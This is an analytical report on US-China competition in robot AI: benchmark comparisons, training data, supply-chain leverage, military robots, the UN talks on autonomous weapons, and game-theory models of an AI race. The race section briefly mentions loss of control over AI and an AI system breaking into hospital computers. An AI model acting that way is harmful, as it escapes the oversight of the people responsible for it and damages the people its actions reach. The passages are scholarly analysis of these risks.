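High scores on LIBERO are weak evidence of how a robot would do elsewhere. *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark published in October 2026, keeps the same tasks but changes the hardware set-up. It reports that on the longest tasks π0.5, a model from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, succeeded 93% of the time with the standard set-up but only 56% after a large change in the camera's position. Nvidia's Cosmos Policy fell from 97% to 47%. A factory that moves a robot's camera may therefore have to retrain the robot.

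### Chinese and American models on the same tasks

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison of models on real robots. It launched with 30 tasks on or around a table, including stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth, plugging in network cables and making a sandwich. The tasks are divided among four types of robot arm, and each model gets 10 attempts at each task, or 300 in all. A model also earns partial credit for completing stages of a task and loses half a point for each retry.

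In RoboChallenge's tests, human testers put the objects back in place between attempts. In the organisers' experience, the same model's success rate on the same task could go from 0% to 100% depending on how testers did this. When a model's own developers ran the tests, they learned by trial and error where to put the objects so that the robot was more likely to succeed. RoboChallenge now lays a reference photograph over the tester's live camera view, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

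Developers can tune one model for all of a robot's tasks or, more easily, a separate model for each task. The results in the table come from Yakefu and colleagues, *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), *DM0* (2026) and China Daily (2026).

| Model | Maker | One model per robot type | One model per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Alibaba, China | 45% | not given |
| DM0 | Dexmal, China | 37% | 62% |
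| Spirit v1.5 | Spirit AI, China | not given | 50% |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, US | 18% | 43% |
| GR00T | Nvidia, US | 15% | not given |

China Daily doesn't specify the setting for Spirit v1.5, but the comparison it reports with π0.5 fits only the second column. With 300 attempts, chance typically shifts a success rate by about 3 percentage points, so Alibaba's lead over Dexmal is probably real, and its lead over π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

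The comparison has problems besides luck. π0.5 dates from April 2025, more than a year before Alibaba's model. College volunteers tuned the single-model version of π0.5, using only about 50 examples per task, whereas Alibaba tuned its own model. Dexmal both runs RoboChallenge and competes in it. The models run on the participants' computers, and the organisers admit that they cannot check which model a participant is using or whether a person is helping. The table also leaves out Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix, two of the best-known American models.

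Even so, the results suggest that China is doing more than following American research on control models. MERICS's judgement that Chinese teams still lacked foundational generalist models quickly became outdated.

No model is close to reliable. Alibaba's model stacked bowls in all 10 attempts but never opened the drawer, while Dexmal's opened it nine times. Neither watered the plant successfully. In *RoboChallenge Annual Report*, Chen (2026) gives the best success rate for any model as 85% on simple picking tasks and 13.3% on tasks with soft objects such as cloth, which are common in homes.

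RoboArena, a rival test, relies on evaluators at several universities. They run two models on a task they choose, without being told which is which, and pick the better one. The first round had more than 600 paired runs at seven institutions (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025, *RoboArena*). In June 2026 Spirit v1.6 took first place with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia model with 1,881 (The Next Web, *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*). If the points work like chess ratings, the leader would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

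The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, by a roboticist who ran an earlier benchmark at Meta, gives reasons to discount even that. RoboArena marks some entries as based on few samples, and Spirit's ranking was low-confidence. Some teams that volunteered as evaluators had not finished their assigned comparisons. Most of the tasks involve picking things up and putting them down with a single arm. The post concludes that there is no clear winner, which seems the right reading of the scores.

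A different kind of software may overtake these models. In Nvidia's ranking for a simulated test of 120 tasks, the top system succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts, or 86%. Nvidia classes it as an "agentic" language model. Such a system typically plans a task and issues commands step by step, instead of converting images directly into movements. The best vision-language-action model visible near the top of the ranking reached 49%. The test was only a simulation, and the systems don't all receive the same sensor data. But if the result carries over to real robots, an advantage in frontier models would also become an advantage in robots.

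### Where the training data comes from

A language model can learn from the internet, but the internet contains almost no records of how hard a hand gripped a cup or how far an elbow turned. "For robotic systems and physical AI, data is the hardest problem," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026.

Teleoperation, in which people steer the robots, is used in China's training centres and produces recordings that match the robot exactly. But it is slow and expensive, and Xiaomi's engineers complain that the data tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks and places.

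Xiaomi collected most of the training data for its own model with handheld grippers, without needing a robot present. People used the grippers to do chores in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites while cameras recorded, producing more than 100,000 hours of recordings. Software then cut these into short clips, and another AI model described how the scene changed in each clip, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. Xiaomi still needed about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to adapt the model to robot bodies and ordinary instructions.

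Alibaba started with 1,933 hours of first-person video. Its software tracks the person's fingers and treats the thumb as one jaw of a gripper and a point between the index and middle fingertips as the other. It then erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot arm there. By repeating this for 15 two-armed robots, Alibaba turned the video into 24,808 hours of synthetic robot data, about two thirds of its model's training data. Fifteen versions of the same video contain much less new information than 15 different videos would.

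Simulation is cheaper still, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. Unitree uses Nvidia's Isaac Lab to train complex movements, and Galbot generated a set of simulated hand grasps with Nvidia's Isaac Sim. Simulation works better for running and jumping than for folding laundry, because cloth is hard to simulate accurately.

### What the state-backed centres add

Large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate training data for start-ups, according to MERICS. The Next Web also mentions state-backed "data factories" in Shenzhen. These facilities help companies that couldn't afford their own robots and operators on that scale.

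The best evidence of these datasets' value is that Alibaba used them to train its model, which relied only on data that anyone can obtain. RoboMIND, which the state-backed Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics helped to build, supplied about 1,400 hours, and the private company AgiBot supplied 2,400. Together they made up about half of the model's recordings from real robots. The American-led collections DROID and Open X-Embodiment supplied only around 1,100 hours. American companies do have large private collections, and the leaderboard post attributes π0.5's lasting strong performance to tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data.

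The Beijing centre is also trying to make data without robots. Its WoW model does this with a learned simulation of the physical world. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Humanoid 'Embodied Brain' Tops Industry Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026) reports that WoW came first in one track of a benchmark that several universities run, though the city has an obvious interest in praising the model.

The centres can easily produce recordings that few others can use, because robots differ in their arms, cameras and software. MERICS notes that there is little standardisation. Alibaba tested how much this matters by training versions of its model with and without a common way of describing movements. It then tried them on four tasks with a robot for which it had no demonstrations of those tasks, only related examples from another robot. The full version succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with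 7.5% for a version that simply combined the different robots' data.

This also weakens Cheung and Cheng's argument in The Wire China that every installed robot becomes a "training instrument". Most of China's installed robots are arms that repeat a fixed program. A control model learns very little about other tasks from a million repetitions of one weld, and the factory owner may not want to share the data.

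### Does more data help with new tasks?

More data has helped robots handle familiar tasks in unfamiliar places. Xiaomi trained versions of one model on different amounts of gripper data and tested them on storing shoes, packing bags, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The tasks had appeared in later training, but the rooms and objects were new.

| Gripper data used in pretraining | Success rate |
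|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points and the last 10,000 hours tested added 6, so returns diminished but didn't stop. The comparison ended at 20,000 hours, so it didn't measure what the other 80,000 contributed.

Xiaomi has weaker evidence for tasks that were not in the earlier robot training. The company gave its finished model an average of nine hours of demonstrations for each of four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. In 10 attempts at each task, the model succeeded 30 times out of 40 (75%), compared with 16 (40%) for π0.5. Xiaomi ran the test itself, and because the two models also differ in design, the test cannot isolate the effect of data.

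Alibaba's experiment isolates the effect of data better, but it measures the error in predicted movements, which is less useful because a smaller error doesn't guarantee a finished task. Its engineers trained on between 1% and 100% of their data and checked the predictions on 154 tasks new to the model. The error fell steadily with each increase in data, provided that all robots' movements were in the common format. However, when the model had 20 demonstrations of inserting a screw, it failed all 10 attempts, as did π0.5.

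The Alibaba results also suggest that general images from the internet can teach a model what a cup looks like in poor light, but that it needs robot data to learn how to reach the cup from a new angle. Models without any robot pretraining coped nearly as well as most others with changes of lighting and background, because the vision-language model had already learned to ignore them. They did much worse when the robot started in an unfamiliar position.

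Models still struggle with completely new combinations of steps, even in simulation. On a kitchen test with multi-step tasks that were not in the training data, Xiaomi's model succeeded 32% of the time, Alibaba's 15% and π0.5 about 1%. On *RoboDojo* (2026), a broader benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, Xiaomi's model had the highest success rate of the models compared, at only 14%. Models have improved, but a buyer who wants a robot to do a new job still has to budget for training demonstrations.

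### What one country could withhold

Magnets are China's most effective means of pressure, and China already requires export licences for some of them. A robot maker can redesign a motor around weaker magnets, but this adds weight to every limb. New supply outside China will take time. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley* reports the bank's estimate that lead times for new facilities are approaching 20 years in some cases.

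Batteries would give China less leverage. A humanoid needs far less battery capacity than a car, so South Korean and Japanese factories could supply many robots without much expansion. If China withheld ordinary motors and actuators, American companies could still build humanoids, but their parts costs would rise towards Morgan Stanley's estimate of $130,000.

The United States could withhold Nvidia's onboard computers. Five Chinese robot makers were among the first companies to receive the newest module, Jetson Thor, and in June 2026 Nvidia chose a Unitree body for its own reference humanoid. Losing these computers would force Chinese companies to adapt their software to other chips and perhaps use smaller models. TurboVLA's low memory use suggests that smaller models would be feasible for some tasks. Huawei has been working on an alternative since at least 2024, when it announced that a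 Leju humanoid used its Pangu model, which it had trained on its own Ascend chips. This showed that Huawei could train a model for robots without Nvidia's data-centre chips, but not that it could make an onboard computer as good as Jetson Thor.

Restrictions on data-centre chips would probably slow robot makers less than developers of frontier models. The largest version of Xiaomi's model has 10.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small compared with frontier models. Tuning a model for one RoboChallenge task typically takes a day on a machine with eight graphics chips, but pretraining on 100,000 hours of video needs far more computing. Washington could also block updates to Nvidia's simulation software, though copies already in China would keep working.

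Neither the US nor the Chinese government controls the supply of the best screws and reducers. To cut China off, the United States would need Japan and Germany to restrict sales by some of their own leading exporters. Losing these parts would hurt Chinese makers of precise industrial humanoids more than makers of humanoids that perform dances.

Neither government can recall published models and data that engineers in the other country have already downloaded. Physical Intelligence has released π0.5, Spirit AI has released Spirit v1.5, and Alibaba showed that a company can top a leaderboard without collecting any robot data of its own. Either government could still stop its companies from publishing their next model.

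## Military robots and the international talks on autonomous weapons

The motors, cameras and control models that make civilian robots more capable can also go into armed ones. China's army has shown four-legged robots carrying rifles, the United States is buying small attack drones in bulk, and Ukraine sends drones and ground robots into battle every day. As far as outsiders can tell, a person still picks the targets for most of these machines. Governments have debated for more than a decade whether the law should require this, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

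### Which decisions a machine makes

Attacking with a robot involves moving it, finding possible targets, choosing one and firing. An autonomous weapon chooses the target and fires without a person. The Turkish broadcaster Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that flies itself to a village but waits for an operator to select a target is not an autonomous weapon.

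| Machine | Status | Moving | Finding a target | Choosing and firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese robot dogs with rifles | Shown in exercises | Person steers, software keeps balance | Person, through the camera | Apparently a person |
| Chinese truck-launched drone swarm | Shown on video | Mostly software | Unclear | Unclear |
| US Switchblade 600 attack drone | In use | Mostly software | Person, through the camera | Person, who can call off the attack |
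| Ukrainian attack drones with automatic final approach | In use | Pilot, then software for the last stretch | Pilot | Pilot chooses, software completes the strike |
| Ukrainian ground robots | In use | Person steers | Person | Person |

Anews points out that public information doesn't always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack, even for weapons already in use. A software update could also allow a weapon that waits for human approval to attack without it, with no visible change to the machine.

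### China and the United States

In May 2024 Chinese soldiers took robot dogs with rifles on their backs to a joint exercise in Cambodia. Chinese state television showed one of the dogs leading infantry into a building while an operator steered it remotely. When journalists came to watch, the handlers kept the dogs on leashes and did not fire the rifles. China displayed heavier "robot wolves" at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. These appearances show that the army has such machines, but not that ordinary units rely on them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to check.

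There is even less evidence on swarms. In 2020 a state-owned Chinese electronics company released a video of a truck launching a salvo of small attack drones from tubes. Drones in a swarm share their positions, so one operator can direct the whole group. But if 48 drones each report a target within four minutes, the operator has only five seconds to judge each one, and approval becomes a formality.

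The US launched its Replicator programme in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years, largely to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. One of its first weapons, the Switchblade 600, flies to an area and sends video to an operator, who selects the target. In 2025 the Pentagon set a larger goal of hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Autonomy is more attractive at this scale because every manually flown drone needs a trained pilot.

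American policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. A commander's decision about when and where to launch might satisfy the judgment requirement, even if the machine then chooses the target.

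### Ukraine and the effect of jamming

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link, which both armies try to jam. A drone is most likely to lose contact in the last few hundred metres, where it flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. Some Ukrainian drones therefore finish the attack by themselves. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software looks for the same pattern in each new camera image and steers towards it. The pilot chooses the target but may be unable to stop the strike if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

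Programming the drone to attack any tank, rather than one specified vehicle, would make it an autonomous weapon. That is a small technical step because the camera and much of the computing hardware are already on board, though recognising tanks reliably is much harder than tracking one vehicle. Jamming encourages armies to take this step, but they have another way to counter it. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands and is unaffected by radio jammers.

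Whether anyone has taken that step in combat is disputed. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) cites Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI limits, who points to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that other activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflict zones, though not widely. All of these campaigners want a ban, so they have a reason to stress how near the danger is, but armies have just as much reason to keep quiet about any use of such weapons.

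Ground robots are less autonomous than drones. In Ukraine they mostly carry ammunition and food forward and wounded soldiers back, and some lay mines or carry machine guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. Soldiers steered the machines from a distance and still made the decisions.

### From the factory to the front

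Civilian industry helps an army most by supplying parts. Finished civilian robots are harder to use in war. A small attack drone needs motors, batteries, cameras and a radio. Chinese factories make all of these cheaply for civilian products, and both Russia and Ukraine have depended on these parts.

Chinese state television said the robot dogs in Cambodia could run for two to four hours on a charge. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, they could travel 5 to 10 kilometres out and return, with no time left to wait for an enemy. Someone also has to bring charged batteries to the front.

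Legged robots can climb stairs and rubble that stop wheeled ones. But deep mud, snow and loose wire can trap them, and if one falls with a heavy load, a soldier may have to go out and lift it. Most ground robots in Ukraine have wheels or tracks.

Jammers can block a ground robot's signal, but so can hills and buildings, because its antenna is close to the ground. Giving the robot more autonomy would help only if its software could handle smoke, damage and unfamiliar streets. The control models in civilian robots are far from being able to do this.

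Robots are harder to maintain at the front than in a factory. Figure's humanoids at the BMW plant worked on a clean floor with technicians nearby, and their forearms still had problems. At the front, soldiers may have to abandon a robot with a broken joint. Armies accept such losses for cheap drones that make a single flight, but the risk makes a humanoid with tens of thousands of dollars of parts a poor purchase.

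China's capacity to make motors and batteries in a long war is therefore a better measure of its military strength than its lead in shipping humanoids, which is a bad one.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six companies promised to keep weapons off their robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Videos of armed robots had been circulating online, and the signatories had made some of those robots, according to The Robot Report.

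The companies' central promise was that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (Fortune, 2022). They made the same promise about their software and said they would not support others in weaponizing either. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible", and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. The pledge thus covers what a signatory does and knowingly assists, but not what a buyer does with a robot from a reseller.

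Nobody enforces the manufacturers' promise. Their letter set up no auditor or penalty and did not require companies to report violations. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that policy was needed to stop "bad actors" from misusing robots, in effect admitting that a promise by manufacturers would not be enough.

The pledge not to weaponize general-purpose robots does not bind manufacturers that did not sign it. One of these, the American company Ghost Robotics, sells four-legged robots to the US and allied governments, and arms makers have fitted guns to them. Its then chief executive said the company would not dictate how government customers used its robots. By December 2022, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped into place by a drone, according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose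 robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

The robots in the Cambodian exercise looked very much like Unitree's. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military, and the footage doesn't contradict this, because Unitree sells its robots openly and an army could buy them through a distributor. The Chinese drone maker DJI had the same problem on a larger scale. It suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones in large numbers.

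A manufacturer could enforce such a pledge by shutting down a misused robot remotely. But hospitals and factories abroad would then have to trust the manufacturer and its government not to shut down their robots too.

### The draft rules

The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for a total of 30 days to draft elements of possible rules, leaving open whether the rules would be binding.

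Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put the result in doubt on the last day of the talks, 4 September 2026. The group nevertheless adopted a text by consensus.

The talks' most useful achievement is an agreed description of the weapons. According to a machine transcript by the United Nations, the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its main function or its designers' purpose. A manufacturer therefore couldn't exempt a drone with an automatic attack mode by arguing that soldiers were meant to fly it by hand.

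The description also distinguishes between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category of targets that the machine searches for. An attack seems to fall outside the description if officers identify a particular tank column and send a drone after it, but it falls inside if they send the drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley.

The rules themselves add less to existing law. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians and barred states from making or acquiring weapons that could not be used lawfully. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. The Red Cross thinks more specific limits are necessary because the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict. It wants a ban on unpredictable systems and on those that target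 people.

The longest-running argument was about human control. The 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the US objected that year that the term was new, not required by law, and understood differently by different states. A later draft described the idea in more detail, for example as oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep.

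Under the final text, control and human judgement are needed to ensure that an attack is lawful. Italy noted that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant human control, and that a machine may act alone within limits a person has approved. On that reading, a commander who approved an area, a time and a type of target would not have to approve each strike.

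The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, records the disappointment of states that wanted more. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations made at the last minute. France listed omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission. The lack of limits on mission changes seems the most serious omission, since a machine that can alter its mission may exceed the limits its commander approved.

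### How Washington and Beijing have positioned themselves

At that meeting the US praised the text, particularly the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement. It asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal duties. Russia saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. China made only a short statement, welcoming the text and calling for a "mutually acceptable" next step.

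China sounds more favourable to a treaty than the US, but its conditions narrow the difference. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and asks states to first agree on how to define the weapons and which of them to regulate.

China's own definition of an unacceptable weapon is very narrow. In a working paper it submitted to the CCW in 2022, such a weapon has five features:

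- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon must have all five features to meet China's definition, so an off switch is enough to exempt it. A drone that searches for people and kills them without approval would be acceptable if its operator could recall it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban based on this definition would prohibit almost nothing, while letting China say that it favours a ban. China accepted a much broader description of autonomous weapons when it joined the consensus in September 2026, but it did not agree to prohibit everything that description covers.

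The United Nations General Assembly has also voted on the subject every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but no state can block them. In the first committee vote in 2023, 164 countries voted in favour, including the US, and five voted against, while China abstained, according to the United Nations. The following year's resolution passed by 166 to 3 but did not start treaty negotiations, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes to vigorous opposition, notably from the US. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 to 6, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

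American votes at the UN on military AI in general became more negative after Trump returned to office. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a resolution that asked states to address the opportunities and dangers of military AI and arranged three days of talks. The US supported a similar resolution in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against this one because it feared the resolution would be a first step towards centralised global control of the technology.

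The United States also voted against a resolution calling for human control over AI in nuclear command systems, although it had affirmed with China in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The United Nations reported that nine countries opposed the resolution in the General Assembly, including France, the United Kingdom and Russia, but not China.

### The November 2026 conference

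The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The table compares the main proposals with the outcome, using reports from The Straits Times and *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that summarises the Guardian's account.

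| Proposal | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| Chair of the conference | Two years | Binding |
| UK, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Not binding |
| Outcome | Two years | Left open |

Russia's objections at the conference defeated the proposal for binding negotiations. Instead, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

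Both descriptions are fair. The group now has a deadline and must draft an actual instrument, which its previous mandate did not require. But the consensus rule that stopped a binding mandate in 2026 will still apply in 2028, and the US and Russia have given no sign of accepting a binding result by then.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for the 1997 landmine ban. The US, China and Russia never joined that ban, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out the countries whose weapons matter most. Such a treaty might still make autonomous weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies. At the preparatory meeting, South Africa and South Korea argued for staying within the CCW, partly because the major military powers are in it.

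### Declarations outside the United Nations

Governments have also written voluntary texts on military AI. The US led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented in February 2023 and opened for endorsement that November. Endorsing states agree to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and build in ways to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers software for logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. It does not provide for inspections or ban any weapons. The first version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version does not.

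The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The summits took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
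| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague text was the only one in the table that both countries endorsed, and it was also the vaguest. It acknowledged the risks and invited states to keep talking. The Seoul blueprint was more specific about keeping humans involved, and China sent a delegation to the summit but did not endorse the document. By the Spanish summit the US had withdrawn its support too, which is consistent with its votes at the UN a few months earlier.

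The experts' September 2026 text is the most detailed document on autonomous weapons that both the United States and China have accepted. They accepted it on the understanding that it created no new legal obligation, and either can still veto anything the experts draft from it.

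## Why each side hurries, and who argues for slowing down

A government that makes its AI companies slow down risks letting the other country's companies overtake them. Much of the debate about US-China competition concerns how large that risk is and whether it outweighs the danger of building powerful AI carelessly. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came out in favour of slowing down, but neither Trump nor Xi took up the idea.

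### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

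A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader will choose as much safety as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. Call the lead Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It gains nothing by overtaking when the two are equal:

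s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ / e

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can afford total safety.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.25. The leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.8. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.6 to win, which would be worth 0.6 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.8 × 0.75), so it has no reason to overtake. If the enmity rose to 0.5 and the leader stayed at 0.8, losing would be worth only 0.4 to the second team and overtaking would still be worth 0.6, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The chance of disaster triples from 20% to 60%, although neither team's ability to build AI has changed.

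The paper's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, no team's capability known | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, all capabilities known | 42% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, no team's capability known | 50% | 80% |
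| Enmity 1, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% |

When two teams know they are nearly level, the leader can do little safety work without losing its lead. Teams that don't know how they compare choose an average level of caution. Public rankings of AI models show developers how they compare with their rivals. Secrecy is a poor solution, though, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it also makes trust, and therefore agreements, harder to achieve.

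### Two countries with many companies

The model assumes that the race ends once, with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, companies release new AI systems every few months, and a company that comes second still has customers. The losers' precautions also matter, because a carelessly built system from the fifth-best company can break into a hospital's computers just as one from the best company can.

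Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that whoever runs the race also chooses the precautions. Neither assumption holds for the United States and China. Their governments worry mainly about each other, while the companies, which make most of the safety decisions, also worry about domestic competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. In the same period, Anthropic was delaying work on its next model. A deal with Beijing wouldn't remove Google's pressure on Anthropic, but an American law covering both companies might.

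Finally, a team in the model can be careful but can't stop. For governments, stopping is at least an option.

### When holding back pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the option to pause, in a model where two countries each choose between that and racing towards superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers and so an informed guess at best. The harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the benefit of winning. Four situations are possible, depending on how harmful a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is.

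| Situation | Leading country | Trailing country |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

A simplified version with two equal countries shows where the trust problem comes from. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, but if only one races, it is certain to win.

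- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C.

When C is below about 2.3, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. When C is above 2.3, the best reply to a pause is to pause and the best reply to racing is to race, so each country does whatever it expects the other to do.

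The difference in value between victory and a safe defeat also matters. If a safe defeat were worth half as much as a victory, the threshold for C would fall from 2.3 to about 0.7. Political rhetoric, however, implies that defeat is worth nothing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China led. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but his questions are good ones, and people who talk of a single decisive victory should answer them.

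The Leuven preprint by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven people who wrote it work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its logic is easy to check, but its weak point is that it relies on how bad Xi and Trump think a catastrophe would be, which nobody can measure. It cites a finding that 64% of Americans want superintelligence to wait until it is demonstrably safe, which may help us gauge Washington's view but is little help with Beijing's.

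*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that fear of catastrophe gives a country no reason to wait in the AI race, however terrible the outcome, because a country that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's AI goes wrong. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that considers striking first has to fear retaliation, and the more destructive the retaliation, the more it would need to gain from striking.

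That conclusion depends on the rival racing regardless. If each country races mainly because it expects the other to, a believable promise to wait lowers the risk for both. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. In Roussel and colleagues' summary, the paper treats the race as a trust dilemma because racing itself makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sensible strategy. One reason to expect war is that if AI really did promise overwhelming power, the country about to lose the race would have a strong incentive to attack before it was over. The more strongly people believe that winning would bring such power, the more they should worry about an attack of this kind.

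### Deterrence by sabotage

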